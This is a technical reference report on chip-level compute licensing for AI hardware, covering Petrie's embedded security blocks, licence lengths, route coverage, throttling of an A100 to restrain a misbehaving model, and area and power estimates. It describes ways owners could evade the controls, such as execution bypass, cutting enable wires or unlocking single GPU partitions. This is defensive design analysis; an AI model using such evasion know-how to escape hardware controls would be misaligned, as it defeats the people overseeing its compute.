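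In Petrie's design, an embedded block that controls a switch counts each packet of data the switch routes as one operation, though routing a packet may involve no arithmetic. The allowance is therefore closer to a measure of activity in one part of the chip than to a budget of floating-point operations, and relating it to the size of a training run requires further assumptions.

A regulator who wants a chip to stop by a certain date would prefer an allowance that expires on that date to one that counts operations. The chip would then need a clock that its owner could not stop or set back. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), hosted on Yoshua Bengio's website, calls for a real-time clock that is protected by tamper detection and resistant to attacks aimed at clocks. Such a clock would be hard to fit into each of 10,000 tiny security blocks.

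Counting the time since the chip was switched on would be much easier. The block could lower its allowance on every clock cycle, whether or not its logic was doing anything. It would not need to keep time while the power was off, because the allowance disappears then. An owner could still make the allowance last longer by slowing the clock. At 1 MHz instead of 2 GHz, one day's allowance would last more than five years, but the chip would do no more work in that time than in one day at full speed. Counting powered-on time seems better than Petrie's rule at stopping owners from hoarding allowance on idle chips. It would also make the blocks that rely on secret bits harder to defeat by guessing. The drawback is that honest owners would use up allowance when their chips had nothing to do.

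The public might care more about how much a deployed AI system does than about how many operations it performs. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) suggest metering deployed AI agents by running time, use of outside tools, or tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In their scheme, the people affected by an agent spend credits each period to support or oppose it. If support is high enough, a signed licence delivers the agent's compute budget to the hardware, up to a separately set safety limit.

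The chip has to count something simpler than tokens, although tokens may be a sensible unit for deciding how much an agent should do. A circuit beside an adder cannot detect a token. The amount of arithmetic per token also depends on the model. If a model uses all its parameters for every token, one with a trillion parameters needs about a thousand times as much arithmetic per token as one with a billion. Software would therefore have to convert a token limit into operations before the blocks could enforce it, and anyone who controlled that software could change the conversion rate.

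### How long a licence should last

Petrie assumes licence periods ranging from half a day to a month. Chandra and colleagues describe such licences as having both a budget and an expiry, but the four rules of the embedded blocks provide only the budget. A "daily" licence in Petrie's design grants enough operations for one day at an assumed rate. A chip working at 40% of that rate takes two and a half days to use them, and operations left unused on an idle chip can still be used after the authoriser has stopped issuing licences.

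The authoriser can therefore limit how much work a chip does after a cut-off, but not the date by which it finishes. The table shows the longest time a chip could keep running at full speed, assuming 2 GHz and one operation per cycle. The first cap lets the chip hold one full licence, and the second lets it hold two so that it can renew before the old one runs out. Without a cap, there is no fixed limit on how long the chip could continue.

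| Licence covers | Counter size for one licence | Longest delay, cap of one licence | Longest delay, cap of two | Rounds in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 48 bits | 1 day | 2 days | 1,826 |
| 7 days | 51 bits | 7 days | 14 days | 261 |
| 30 days | 53 bits | 30 days | 60 days | 61 |

Monthly licences are too long for Petrie's purpose. A training run on 10,000 H100s would pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk in about a month, so the chips' owner could start one on the day of the cut-off and finish or nearly finish it. With 100,000 chips the same run would take about three days, so even weekly licences would be too long for the largest sites.

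If licences were very short, a network failure could stop honest owners' chips from working. But if chips must keep working through a three-day outage, they must always hold at least three days of allowance, and a disobedient owner can spend that reserve after being cut off.

More frequent renewals would still help. Suppose the authoriser wants every chip to have at least three days in reserve. If it renews once a week, each renewal has to bring the allowance up to ten days so that three are left when the next is due. If it tops the chips up twice a day, the allowance never has to exceed three and a half days. Both schedules protect equally well against an outage, but the second cuts the worst-case delay by almost two-thirds. It requires more requests and more signing, which hash trees would keep manageable. Small, frequent top-ups with a cap therefore look like the best arrangement for sites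 with a reliable power supply.

An authoriser could vary the size of top-ups, giving smaller ones to owners in places where smuggling is common or to very large sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect renewals to be automatic in normal conditions but refused for chips that have moved to a prohibited country or belong to a prohibited owner.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility of always allowing a basic set of safe actions, so that the owner could still use the chip for these after a licence lapsed. A guarantee processor might be able to do this because it can inspect the work going into the chip. Petrie's blocks have access only to the operations passing through them and could not identify which ones were safe.

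### Earlier hardware that counts uses

Engineers have been building limits on use into hardware for at least two decades, mostly to protect payments, passwords and copyrighted files. *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) showed how one Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip found in many computers, could support a very large number of counters that only ever go up, even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. The paper also proposed count-limited objects, such as an encryption key that works only while its counter is within a certain range. For example, a shop could sell a film that the buyer can play ten times, and the buyer could not get more plays by restoring an old copy of the file.

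Petrie's firmware design needs a rising counter of this kind, but his main embedded block does not. *Offline Count-Limited Certificates*, from the same group, describes a more modest protocol that guarantees only that someone will detect any use beyond the limit. That might be enough for a regulator who can punish the owner afterwards, but it would not stop someone from using a hidden chip.

Hardware can also enforce a limit by wearing out. *Lemonade from Lemons* (2017) proposes security circuits made from components that fail after a roughly predictable number of uses. Its example is a smartphone whose owner logs in up to 50 times a day for five years, or about 91,250 times. Components that last for little more than that many attempts would prevent a thief from trying millions of passwords. The limit is statistical because components vary in how many uses they last.

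Component wear could not replace Petrie's usage allowance, because a block running at 2 GHz would reach 91,250 operations in about 46 microseconds and worn-out components cannot be restored. Wear might be able to limit the number of licences a block accepts over its lifetime, which is much smaller. Five years of daily licences come to 1,826. The antifuse counter in one of Petrie's alternative blocks serves a similar purpose and keeps an exact count.

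Ageing can also show that a chip has been used. Manufacturers can build in ageing sensors to catch dealers who sell recycled chips as new. *Silicon Dating* (2020) presents a way to detect recycled chips without such sensors, using the memory that ordinary chips already contain. This does not count operations, but it might help an inspector check whether chips that had supposedly stayed in storage had been running.

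The closest commercial example was Intel On Demand, which the RAND group, Al Ramiah and colleagues and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* all cite as a precedent. Intel announced it in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon, according to TechSpot, and later offered it on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. Customers could pay to activate circuits already in the processor, such as accelerators for encryption and data analysis. They could pay once for permanent access or pay only when they used the extra circuits.

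Intel appears to have abandoned the programme. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the company archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents about it from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the newer Xeon 6 processors do not have the feature. Customers had objected to paying again for circuits in a processor they already owned, and Tom's Hardware doubts that the programme ever became popular.

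Intel On Demand still shows that a manufacturer can sell processors with licensed functions. It appears to have failed for commercial reasons, and a law requiring licences would not depend on customers liking them. But it is a weak precedent for Petrie's blocks, because Intel locked only optional accelerators, and a Xeon without a licence still worked as an ordinary processor.

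## How the blocks stop the chip

Each security block does a small job that the rest of the chip depends on, and stops doing it when its usage allowance reaches zero. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that routes packets of data. Each packet carries an address, and the switch sends the packet left if the first bit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. A block could instead do addition. Most of an AI model's computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results, so a chip without working adders is of little use for AI.

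In Petrie's design, the switch is part of the block, so an attacker who destroys the block also destroys the switch. It would be simpler to put the switch outside the block and connect the two with an "enable" wire, but an attacker could then cut the wire, tie the switch's end of it to the supply voltage, and bypass the block entirely.

This moves the enable wire but does not entirely remove it, because the switch still depends on a signal inside the block that indicates whether any allowance is left. Petrie therefore proposes placing the transistors that carry this signal next to those that do the switching, so that anyone who tampers with one set risks breaking the other.

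Combining the check with the job also keeps an owner from skipping the check, because no packet can get through the switch without passing it. Petrie had raised the risk of owners skipping the check in the 2024 firmware design.

Petrie does not specify whether halted logic holds its data back or passes on wrong data. A halted switch could easily hold packets back. The parts waiting for them would stop, the backlog would spread, and the chip would freeze until a licence arrived, after which it might continue where it left off. Adders are harder to pause because arithmetic units usually work in lockstep. A halted adder might output zeros instead, and the chip would keep computing with the wrong numbers. If an honest owner's licence arrived an hour late, a freeze would delay the work by an hour, while wrong numbers could ruin a training run.

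### Where a block fits

A signal on a chip has to get through the logic between one storage point and the next within one clock cycle, which at 2 GHz lasts 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Any time left over is called timing slack. If the logic takes 450 picoseconds, the slack is 50 picoseconds.

A security block adds at least one more gate for the signal to pass through. In an invented example, this gate takes 20 picoseconds, which fits easily into a slack of 50 picoseconds. But if the original logic took 490 picoseconds, the total would be 510, and the whole chip would have to slow down to about 1.96 GHz. The signature check takes far longer than one tick, but it does not affect the deadline because the block does it in advance and stores the result.

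Petrie would put the blocks where signals have plenty of time to spare within a clock cycle, which probably favours switches over adders. Designers push the main arithmetic units close to the clock's limit, whereas data crossing the chip already takes many cycles, so one more would make little difference. Designers could add a register before the extra gate to give it a full cycle of its own.

A block could be added with little slowdown where circuits have timing slack, but those places might not include every route that data can take through the chip.

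### Covering every route

Petrie describes an attack called execution bypass, in which the owner rewrites a program to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. This would be worse than most physical attacks, because the owner could copy the program to any number of chips for free. To prevent it, Petrie proposes that auditors check the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks control every route for computation and data.

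An example made up for this reference shows what the auditors would look for. A chip has three arithmetic units, A, B and C. Data leaves memory through switch 1, which leads to A and B, or switch 2, which leads to B and C. Results leave through switch 3, which serves A and B, or switch 4, which serves B and C. This gives six routes from memory to output. The designers can include only four blocks, and the table compares two ways of placing them.

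| Route | Blocks crossed if switches 1, 2, 3 and 4 are gated | Blocks crossed if switches 1 and 3 and units A and B are gated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → A → 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 → B → 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 → B → 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 → B → 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 → B → 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 → C → 4 | 2 | 0 |

The second placement leaves one route completely open, although its average of about 1.8 blocks per route is close to the first placement's 2. An owner could send all the work through unit C and use a third of the chip's arithmetic without a licence. The security of a placement therefore depends on its weakest route, and adding blocks to other routes does not help.

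A real chip has far too many routes to list, but an auditor can find the weakest one with the methods navigation software uses. The auditor gives each gated part a length of 1 and every other part a length of 0, so that a route's length is the number of blocks it crosses. The auditor then looks for the shortest route from memory through an arithmetic unit to an output. Real chips also send results back to memory for further work, so the auditor must count each block only once, even if a route passes through it again.

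The map also has to include the testing and debugging connections, and the parts that fetch licences, which no block can control. A small control processor could do some arithmetic without a licence, but too slowly to matter. The processor would be a problem if it could send data to the main arithmetic units by a route that avoided the blocks.

El-Hadedy achieved a simpler kind of coverage in the FPGA prototype. The accelerator starts a job when something writes to its control registers, and only the gate is connected to them. Software on the processor can reach only one region of the programmable logic, which belongs to the gate, and El-Hadedy disabled the processor's second general-purpose port. The address map that the design tools generated along with the tested circuit shows no other route.

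That map was short enough to check by eye because the prototype controls only commands. The accelerator reads its inputs and writes its results through its own three memory ports. Controlling only commands is enough when the attacker is software. Petrie's attacker can also alter the chip and might try to start the accelerator by bypassing the gate, so the blocks have to control the data as well.

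### Chips that partly work

Petrie argues that if any local part of an AI chip is broken, the overall computation will be faulty, but gives no evidence for this. The claim is wrong in general. Manufacturers routinely sell GPUs with some cores disabled, because a few cores on a large die often have defects. The full H100 design has 144 cores, and the main data-centre version uses 132. The chip works normally because it sends no work to the other 12.

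Ma and Forzani also switched off cores in their simulated A100. Nearly every program they tried ran more slowly, but a slower chip can still be useful to a smuggler. The owner of a partly unlocked chip would have to keep work away from the locked cores, as the manufacturer does with defective ones. Doing so may require control over the chip's startup settings.

Security can depend heavily on whether the whole chip needs every block to work or each core needs only its own blocks. Suppose designers spread 10,000 blocks evenly over 132 cores, about 76 per core, and an attacker can defeat any given block 99% of the time. If the chip needs every block, the attacker's chance of unlocking it is less than one in 10^43. If each core needs only its own 76 blocks, the chance of unlocking a given core is about 47%, and the attacker ends up with around 62 working cores. These figures are this report's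 own calculations and assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

Designers can prevent this by putting blocks on paths that all the cores share. If 1,000 of the 10,000 blocks were on such paths, and the chip needed all 1,000, the same method would produce a usable chip only about once in 23,000 attempts. The shared L2 cache, which holds data on its way between the cores and main memory, is a natural place for these blocks. Ma and Forzani model the A100's L2 cache as 40 banks. GPUs normally spread data across all the banks, so locking one would cut off about a fortieth of any large matrix. To avoid that bank, the owner would have to leave small gaps throughout the memory.

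Even the L2 cache is not always shared. Ma and Forzani mention Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which divides a chip into partitions, each with its own cores and its own portion of the cache and memory. Cloud companies use it to keep customers apart. An attacker could use it to unlock one partition and ignore the rest. Designers would have to put enough blocks in every partition, or on parts that all the partitions share, such as the connections that bring in commands and data.

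Neural networks also tolerate some errors in their arithmetic. Many models work well with numbers rounded to eight bits, and a few halted adders that output zeros might do little harm. A permanent fault affects the same calculations every time, so a model trained on the faulty chip might learn to compensate. Nobody appears to have tested how many of Petrie's blocks could halt before a model became useless, although a simulation could test this without new hardware.

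Until someone does, it would be safer for blocks to control where data goes than to control its values. A model may still work when a number is slightly wrong, but a packet that never arrives can stop everything that depends on it. Petrie's switch is therefore safer than the adder, and it is also easier to fit into the clock's deadline.

### Every block or most of them

The introduction to Petrie's paper says that an attacker must get around every block, but the description of the design says a majority of them. Which is right depends on how the blocks are arranged.

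If all the work has to pass through the blocks one after another, a single locked block stops all of it, so an attacker has to defeat every block. If the blocks instead control separate copies of the same component, such as cores, each copy the attacker unlocks adds to the chip's performance, and defeating half the blocks gives roughly half the performance. In that case, the attacker has to defeat a majority of the blocks only if they want most of the chip's performance.

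A smuggler with plenty of chips might not need to unlock the whole of each one. Unlocking a tenth of each of 100,000 chips would provide as much arithmetic as unlocking 10,000 whole chips. It would take the same number of successful attacks on blocks, but the smuggler could choose the easiest blocks on each chip.

Most real layouts would fall somewhere in between. In the first placement in the table above, an attacker who defeated switches 1 and 3 could use units A and B, gaining two-thirds of the arithmetic by defeating half the blocks. A total, such as 10,000 blocks, does not show how much performance an attacker gains by defeating some of them, so a useful specification for a real chip would state how many blocks an attacker has to defeat to get, say, 10%, 50% and 100% of its performance.

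### Stopping the chip or slowing it down

An unlicensed chip stops completely under both of Petrie's designs and the CNAS (2024) proposal, but runs at 1% of its normal performance under the RAND scheme that Ansari describes.

A slowed chip still produces correct results, so a late licence does not spoil an honest owner's work in progress, and the owner can still run diagnostics or save a partly trained model. The regulator loses little as long as the number of chips is moderate. By this reference's calculation, 10,000 H100s running at 1% speed could do as much computation as 100 at full speed, and would take almost eight years to pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A million slowed chips would pass it in about a month.

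Ma and Forzani have made the most detailed study of how to slow an AI chip. They are mainly concerned with a misbehaving AI model, and they prefer slowing the chip to stopping it because an operator may not be sure that a model is dangerous. They simulated an A100 running typical matrix multiplications from three language models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B).

The tests covered the two stages of a language model's work separately. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a great deal of arithmetic and reuses the same data many times. In the second, called decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

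The table shows the four selected restrictions. Three reduce a resource to an eighth of its normal level, and the fourth makes the L2 cache take up to eight times as long to respond. Shared memory is a small, fast store inside each core, and a flip-flop is a circuit that holds one bit.

| Restriction | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode | Cycles until speed settles | Added flip-flops |
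|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 | 5,120 |
| Slower L2 response | 3% | 80% | No figure given | 10,680 |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 | 10,400 |
| Fewer shared-memory accesses | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 | 0 |

A smaller cache slows prefill because the chip has to fetch the same data from main memory repeatedly. It hardly affects decode, which reuses little data. Longer delays slow decode but hardly affect prefill because, unlike in decode, the chip has enough other work to do while it waits.

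No single restriction in the table greatly slows both stages. Slowing the clock of the network that connects the cores to the cache came closest, with losses of 87% and 59%. Ma and Forzani left it out of their final four because it also disrupts other programs, and they wanted to slow only AI. A regulator dealing with an unlicensed chip would not have that concern and might well prefer this restriction.

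Combining restrictions is another option, but their effects don't simply multiply. In most of the pairs that Ma and Forzani tested, the second restriction added less than it would have alone, because the first was already slowing the chip. A few pairs, such as a smaller L2 cache and slower main memory during prefill, slowed the chip more than their separate effects would predict. The paper says the terms in its formula for measuring this interaction stand for performance, but that gives the wrong sign. The formula matches the paper's description if the terms stand for running time.

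A regulator would probably need at least two restrictions, because owners can change how they use a chip. When Ma and Forzani varied how many tokens the chip processed together, longer cache delays worked well for batches below roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens, and the other three restrictions worked well for larger ones. If a chip had only the delay, its owner could avoid much of the effect by serving more users at once.

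All four restrictions switch on within one clock cycle, but the chip takes longer to settle at its new speed. The smaller cache takes the longest, about 80,000 cycles, because data already in the closed-off part stays usable until new data replaces it. Ma and Forzani convert this to about 50 milliseconds at the A100's 1,410 MHz, but the correct figure is about 57 microseconds. Either delay would be trivial for a chip whose licence lasts for days.

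The added circuitry is also small. Ma and Forzani summarise it as under about 10,000 flip-flops per restriction, although two of their totals are slightly higher. All four restrictions together would need 26,200 flip-flops.

The main shortcoming for a licensing scheme is that the chip remains too fast. With an 80% loss of speed, 10,000 chips would still do the work of 2,000. If training slowed by the same proportion, they would pass the EU's threshold in about five months (calculated for this reference). Ma and Forzani did not test training, but it relies on large matrix multiplications, as prefill does, so a smaller cache would probably slow it much more than longer delays would.

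Stronger restrictions would need very little extra circuitry. The circuit that limits L2 responses uses a counter to let one through at a set interval of up to eight cycles. Allowing one every hundred cycles would require a 7-bit counter instead of a 3-bit one in each of the 40 banks, which adds 160 flip-flops. If speed kept falling in proportion to the response rate, prefill would drop to about 3% of its normal speed and decode to 6 or 7%. This rough extrapolation, made for this reference, suggests that a fallback close to RAND's 1% is achievable.

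Such a limiter could also serve as the gated logic in some of Petrie's blocks. It controls a path that many cores share, and it holds data back without corrupting it. However, it would have to be inside the blocks. In Ma and Forzani's version, a selection signal from outside the limiter sets the speed, and an attacker with physical access could try to hold that signal at the full-speed setting.

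## How much of the chip the blocks take up

Petrie estimates that 10,000 security blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. He counts only the circuit that checks signatures, because he considers the rest of a block small. He puts this circuit at about 9,000 gate equivalents. At four transistors each, that is 36,000 transistors per block, which he rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, and the H100 has 80 billion. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100* lists the die area as 814 mm², so the blocks would cover about 4 mm². Each would be a square about 20 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) across. Figures in this section without a named source are this reference's own calculations.

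The arithmetic is correct, but the starting figure of 9,000 gate equivalents is for a circuit that cannot check a signature. Ansari repeats the result as "less than 1%" without making a separate estimate.

### What 9,000 gates can do

The figure comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), which describes a very small processor for low-power devices. Memory accounts for about 60% of its 8,958 gate equivalents. The processor performs only point multiplication, the repeated addition of a point to itself, which takes 285,000 clock cycles.

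Checking an ECDSA signature requires two point multiplications, a hash and some ordinary whole-number arithmetic. Wenger and Hutter also built a version that does all of this. It takes 605,000 cycles per check and needs 16,005 gate equivalents, or about 64,000 transistors. That is 60% more transistors than Petrie allows for an entire block, and 10,000 copies would use 0.8% of the H100's transistors.

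The full checker is so much larger partly because the processor uses a binary curve. Adding numbers in a binary field involves no carrying between digits, so the circuits can be small. But ECDSA also needs ordinary arithmetic with carrying, and the circuits for that offset the reduction in size. *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011) compares a binary curve with a prime curve, which uses ordinary arithmetic throughout. The binary processor was 20% smaller for point multiplication alone, but 5.5% larger once both could check signatures.

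The curve in the 9,000-gate design is also too weak for this purpose. It uses 163-bit numbers, and the best general attack on such a curve takes about 2^81 steps, compared with 2^128 for a 256-bit curve. New signatures with that level of security have not met American standards since the end of 2013. The full checker also uses the hash function SHA-1, and researchers published a SHA-1 collision (two messages with the same hash) in 2017.

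A checker for a 256-bit curve would be larger still. In Wenger and Hutter's 192-bit prime-curve design, the processor takes 4,066 gate equivalents, the program memory 7,589 and the data memory 4,088. Moving to 256 bits would make the stored numbers a third longer and the program perhaps a quarter longer, because the program lists every step of a long multiplication. The total would then be about 19,000 gate equivalents. A modern hash function would bring it to roughly 20,000, or 80,000 transistors, twice Petrie's estimate. At that size, the smallest published SLH-DSA circuit would be less than four times as large as the ECDSA checker, rather than eight times.

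Such a check would take about 3.4 million cycles, or 1.7 milliseconds at 2 GHz. At two checks a day, designers can ignore speed and choose the smallest circuit.

Nearly half of the 192-bit checker's area is program memory, and all 10,000 blocks would store the same program. Sharing one copy would save a lot of space, but the blocks would no longer be independent, and an attacker could feed false instructions to all of them from one place.

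### From transistors to square millimetres

The blocks' share of the chip's transistors equals their share of its area only if they are as dense as the rest of the chip. The H100 averages 98 million transistors per mm², but memory is denser than logic, and the circuits that drive connections to other chips are much less dense.

A gate equivalent is already a unit of area. Engineers calculate it by dividing a circuit's area by that of one simple gate, so Petrie's conversion to transistors is only approximate. It works well for at least one part of the checker, the memory. In the 192-bit design, the memory holds 174 words of 16 bits, which would take about 16,700 transistors at six per bit. Multiplying the memory's gate equivalents by four, as Petrie does, gives 16,400.

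Layout probably introduces a larger error. Wenger and Hutter's sizes come from software that turns a circuit description into a list of gates, and they put their margin of error at 20%. Arranging those gates on a die requires gaps for wiring. If the gates filled three-quarters of the space, the area would be a third larger, and 10,000 checkers of 80,000 transistors each would cover about 1.3% of the H100 instead of 1%. Thousands of small checkers might waste more space than one large circuit, since each has its own edges.

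Scaling an old circuit's area by the names of the manufacturing processes is even less reliable. Names such as "4 nm" once referred to a physical length on the chip, but no longer do. Wccftech lists Nvidia's GP100, made on a 16 nm process, with 15.3 billion transistors on 610 mm², and its successor, the 12 nm GV100, with 21.1 billion on 815 mm². Transistor density rose by 3% between the two, whereas scaling by the process names would predict a rise of 78%.

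### The rest of the block

Rounding the signature circuit's 36,000 transistors up to 40,000 leaves 4,000 for everything else. A 64-bit usage allowance and a 128-bit nonce need 192 flip-flops, which at about 24 transistors each would use about 4,600, more than the rounding leaves.

The table gives a fuller estimate for the main design. The sizes are assumptions meant to show which parts matter, not measurements.

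| Part of the block | Assumption | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | 20,000 gate equivalents | 80,000 |
| Usage allowance | 64-bit counter | 2,600 |
| Two spare counters | Same as the first | 5,100 |
| Nonce | 128 flip-flops | 3,100 |
| Licence buffer | 64 bytes of memory | 3,100 |
| Random number generator and tests | 500 gate equivalents | 2,000 |
| Glitch detector and network connection | 500 gate equivalents | 2,000 |
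| Total | | About 98,000 |

Petrie proposes the spare counters so that an attacker could not reset the allowance by altering a single circuit. He cites a random number generator with only 70 transistors, but a practical block would need several of these, plus tests to detect if one gets stuck or becomes biased. The glitch detector detects sudden changes in voltage that an attacker might use to make the block skip a check. It is partly analogue, so it would shrink less than the other circuits on a newer manufacturing process.

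The licence buffer could be smaller, because the checker's memory has to hold the signature anyway. Hash trees would not enlarge the buffer much, because a block could process the intermediate hashes one at a time as they arrived. A block that stored the whole 512-byte licence would need almost 25,000 transistors to hold it.

Connecting the blocks takes little wire. Spread evenly over an H100, 10,000 blocks would be about 0.29 mm apart, and one wire visiting all of them would be almost three metres long. At 100 million bits per second, it could deliver 640 kB of signatures in about 0.05 seconds. The wire would run in the metal layers above the transistors and use silicon only for the small amplifiers along its length. A real chip would need several such wires, because a break in a single wire could cut off every block beyond it. These wires would also compete for space with the chip's own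 wires, and in crowded areas wiring space is often scarcer than silicon.

At about 98,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 1.2% of the H100's transistors. Petrie's estimate of "less than 1%" is therefore slightly low for a block with a modern curve and all its supporting parts, but his conclusion that the blocks are small still holds.

### Antifuses in the alternative designs

Two of Petrie's alternative blocks need a lot of permanent memory. The block that replaces random nonces with a counter has 2,000 antifuses, and the block that compares secret bits has 10,000. If every block on the chip compared secret bits, the chip would need 100 million antifuses.

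Antifuses are hard to shrink because writing one requires a high voltage, which the thin transistors of modern logic cannot withstand, so the circuits that select an antifuse and carry the voltage to it must be larger. If we assume that each antifuse and its share of these circuits takes up 0.1 µm², 2,000 antifuses would add 200 µm² to a block, which is half the area of Petrie's original block. Across 10,000 blocks, the antifuses and these circuits would take up about 0.25% of the die.

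The other design needs no signature circuit, but its 10,000 antifuses would take up 1,000 µm², about as much as the whole block in the table. The two kinds of block might therefore end up roughly the same size. Omitting cryptography would still remove the risk that somebody breaks it.

### The AES figure

For the variant that shares a secret key with the authoriser, Petrie gives an area of 20 µm² for an AES core protected against power measurements on a 40 nm process, which is too small to be right. One simple gate in Wenger and Hutter's 90 nm process takes up 3.136 µm². Even if gate dimensions had shrunk in proportion to the process names, a gate at 40 nm would take up about 0.62 µm², so only 32 would fit in 20 µm². AES has to store 128 bits of data as well as the key, and 32 gates could not hold even a small part of that.

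Petrie cites *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which describes a core at least 55% smaller than the best earlier design of its kind. Savings of that size cannot explain the discrepancy. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues needed 2,400 gate equivalents for an unprotected core, the smallest they knew of. At 40 nm, that core would take up about 1,500 µm², or 75 times Petrie's figure.

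Protection makes the core larger. The usual method, masking, splits each secret value into two or more random-looking parts, so that measuring any one part reveals nothing about the secret. *An Efficient Side-Channel Protected AES Implementation with Arbitrary Protection Order* (Gross, Mangard and Korak, 2016) describes a masked core of about 6,000 gate equivalents that takes 246 cycles. At 40 nm, it would take up about 3,700 µm². Engineers can strengthen this design's protection by splitting values into more parts, but this takes more area. Stronger protection may be necessary, since Moradi and colleagues found that their own protected version was still vulnerable to some sophisticated attacks.

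These cores use 128-bit keys, while Petrie wants 256-bit keys. Storing the extra 128 bits in two masked parts would take about 1,500 gate equivalents, so a protected AES-256 core might need 8,000 gate equivalents in total, or 32,000 transistors. Ten thousand of these cores would use 0.4% of the H100's transistors.

Petrie concludes that a modern accelerator could hold tens of thousands of AES blocks in less than 1% of its area. This holds if only the AES core is counted, since 1% of the H100's transistors would be enough for 25,000 cores. With the other parts from the table, each block needs about 50,000 transistors, so the same 1% would be enough for 16,000 blocks. An AES block would still be about half the size of one that checks ECDSA signatures.

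Designers could probably make the core smaller by letting it run more slowly. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact and Low Latency First-Order AES Implementations with Low Randomness*, observe that most masked designs optimise only one of area, speed and use of random bits, often at the expense of the other two. Their own designs finish in 31 or 40 cycles, which is faster than a security block needs.

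### How the total changes

The next table shows the share of a chip's transistors for different sizes and numbers of blocks. The smallest size is Petrie's, the middle one is close to the fuller estimate, and the largest leaves room for some of the quantum-resistant circuits. At four transistors per gate equivalent, the published Falcon circuit would need 464,000 transistors and the smallest SLH-DSA circuit 292,000.

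The current chip in the comparison is Nvidia's Rubin, which the company announced in January 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, it has 336 billion transistors on two dies.

| Transistors per block | H100, 1,000 blocks | H100, 10,000 blocks | Rubin, 1,000 blocks | Rubin, 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.12% |
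| 100,000 | 0.13% | 1.25% | 0.03% | 0.30% |
| 400,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 0.12% | 1.2% |

The Rubin figures are lower because the chip has more than four times as many transistors as the H100, but 10,000 blocks might not protect it as well as they protect an H100. Rubin has more routes for data, and an attacker who unlocks one gains much more computing power than from one H100. Keeping the same number of blocks per transistor would take 42,000 blocks, and the percentages would then match those for the H100. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* reports that Rubin's two dies can apparently operate independently. If so, each die would need enough blocks of its own to stop it working.

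Quantum-resistant blocks could take up more than 5% of an H100. If 10,000 blocks each had as much data memory as the OpenTitan version of ML-DSA, that memory alone would use 20% of the chip's transistors. Manufacturers would not accept that, so using ML-DSA would require a much smaller circuit or far fewer blocks.

Mixing two sizes of block would take up less of the chip than using only the larger ones. If 9,000 blocks had 100,000 transistors each and 1,000 had 400,000, they would take up 1.6% of the chip in total. Replacing another thousand of the smaller blocks with larger ones would add just under 0.4 percentage points. The weaknesses reported in December 2026 may affect elliptic curves, so this seems a small amount of space to give up for blocks that do not rely on those curves, provided the chip cannot work without those blocks.

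Blocks that rely only on hash functions might be smaller, but not by a large margin. Wenger and Hutter noted in 2011 that their 9,000-gate processor was smaller than most of the candidates for the SHA-3 hash standard. A hash-based block could therefore be closer in size to an ECDSA block than one would expect from its simpler mathematics.

### A related circuit that exists in code

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Forzani's kill-switch module. Forzani reports that its cryptographic circuit would take up less than one millionth of a GPU's die. In circuit-code tests on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, the module accepted genuine triggers, rejected repeated ones, and turned the restriction on and off. It took 1,376 cycles per trigger, compared with 605,000 for Wenger and Hutter's ECDSA check.

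This estimate is compatible with Petrie's. One millionth of the H100's transistors is 80,000, while Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block. If Forzani's module were close to its upper size limit, 10,000 copies would take up almost 1% of the die.

The module also does a different job. It uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, in which both sides hold the same secret key, so it needs no elliptic-curve arithmetic, which largely explains its speed. It uses a counter to reject old triggers, so it does not need to generate random nonces, and it keeps no usage allowance. The figure of one millionth covers only the cryptographic circuit. Most importantly, a chip needs just one module, so Forzani did not have to fit thousands of them between working circuits. The throttling circuits that Ma and Forzani simulated need roughly 10,000 flip-flops each, but they too appear only once per chip.

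Forzani's result supports the view that authentication takes up little of the chip, especially with a shared secret key. Estimating the area of Petrie's main design would require laying out a complete block on a modern process and placing thousands of copies in a real accelerator.

### Power

Checking licences would use almost no energy. In Wenger and Hutter's simulations of a 130 nm chip, one check on the 192-bit prime curve took 57 microjoules. Ten thousand blocks each checking two licences a day would use a little over one joule a day in total. An H100 running at the 700-watt limit that Spheron lists uses about 60 million joules a day.

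If all the blocks ran their checks at once at the full speed of 2 GHz, their circuits would briefly draw about 800 watts in total, more than the entire chip is supposed to use. A modern manufacturing process would reduce this considerably, but the simplest remedy is to run the checks more slowly. At 10 MHz, the circuits would draw about 4 watts in total for 0.14 seconds.

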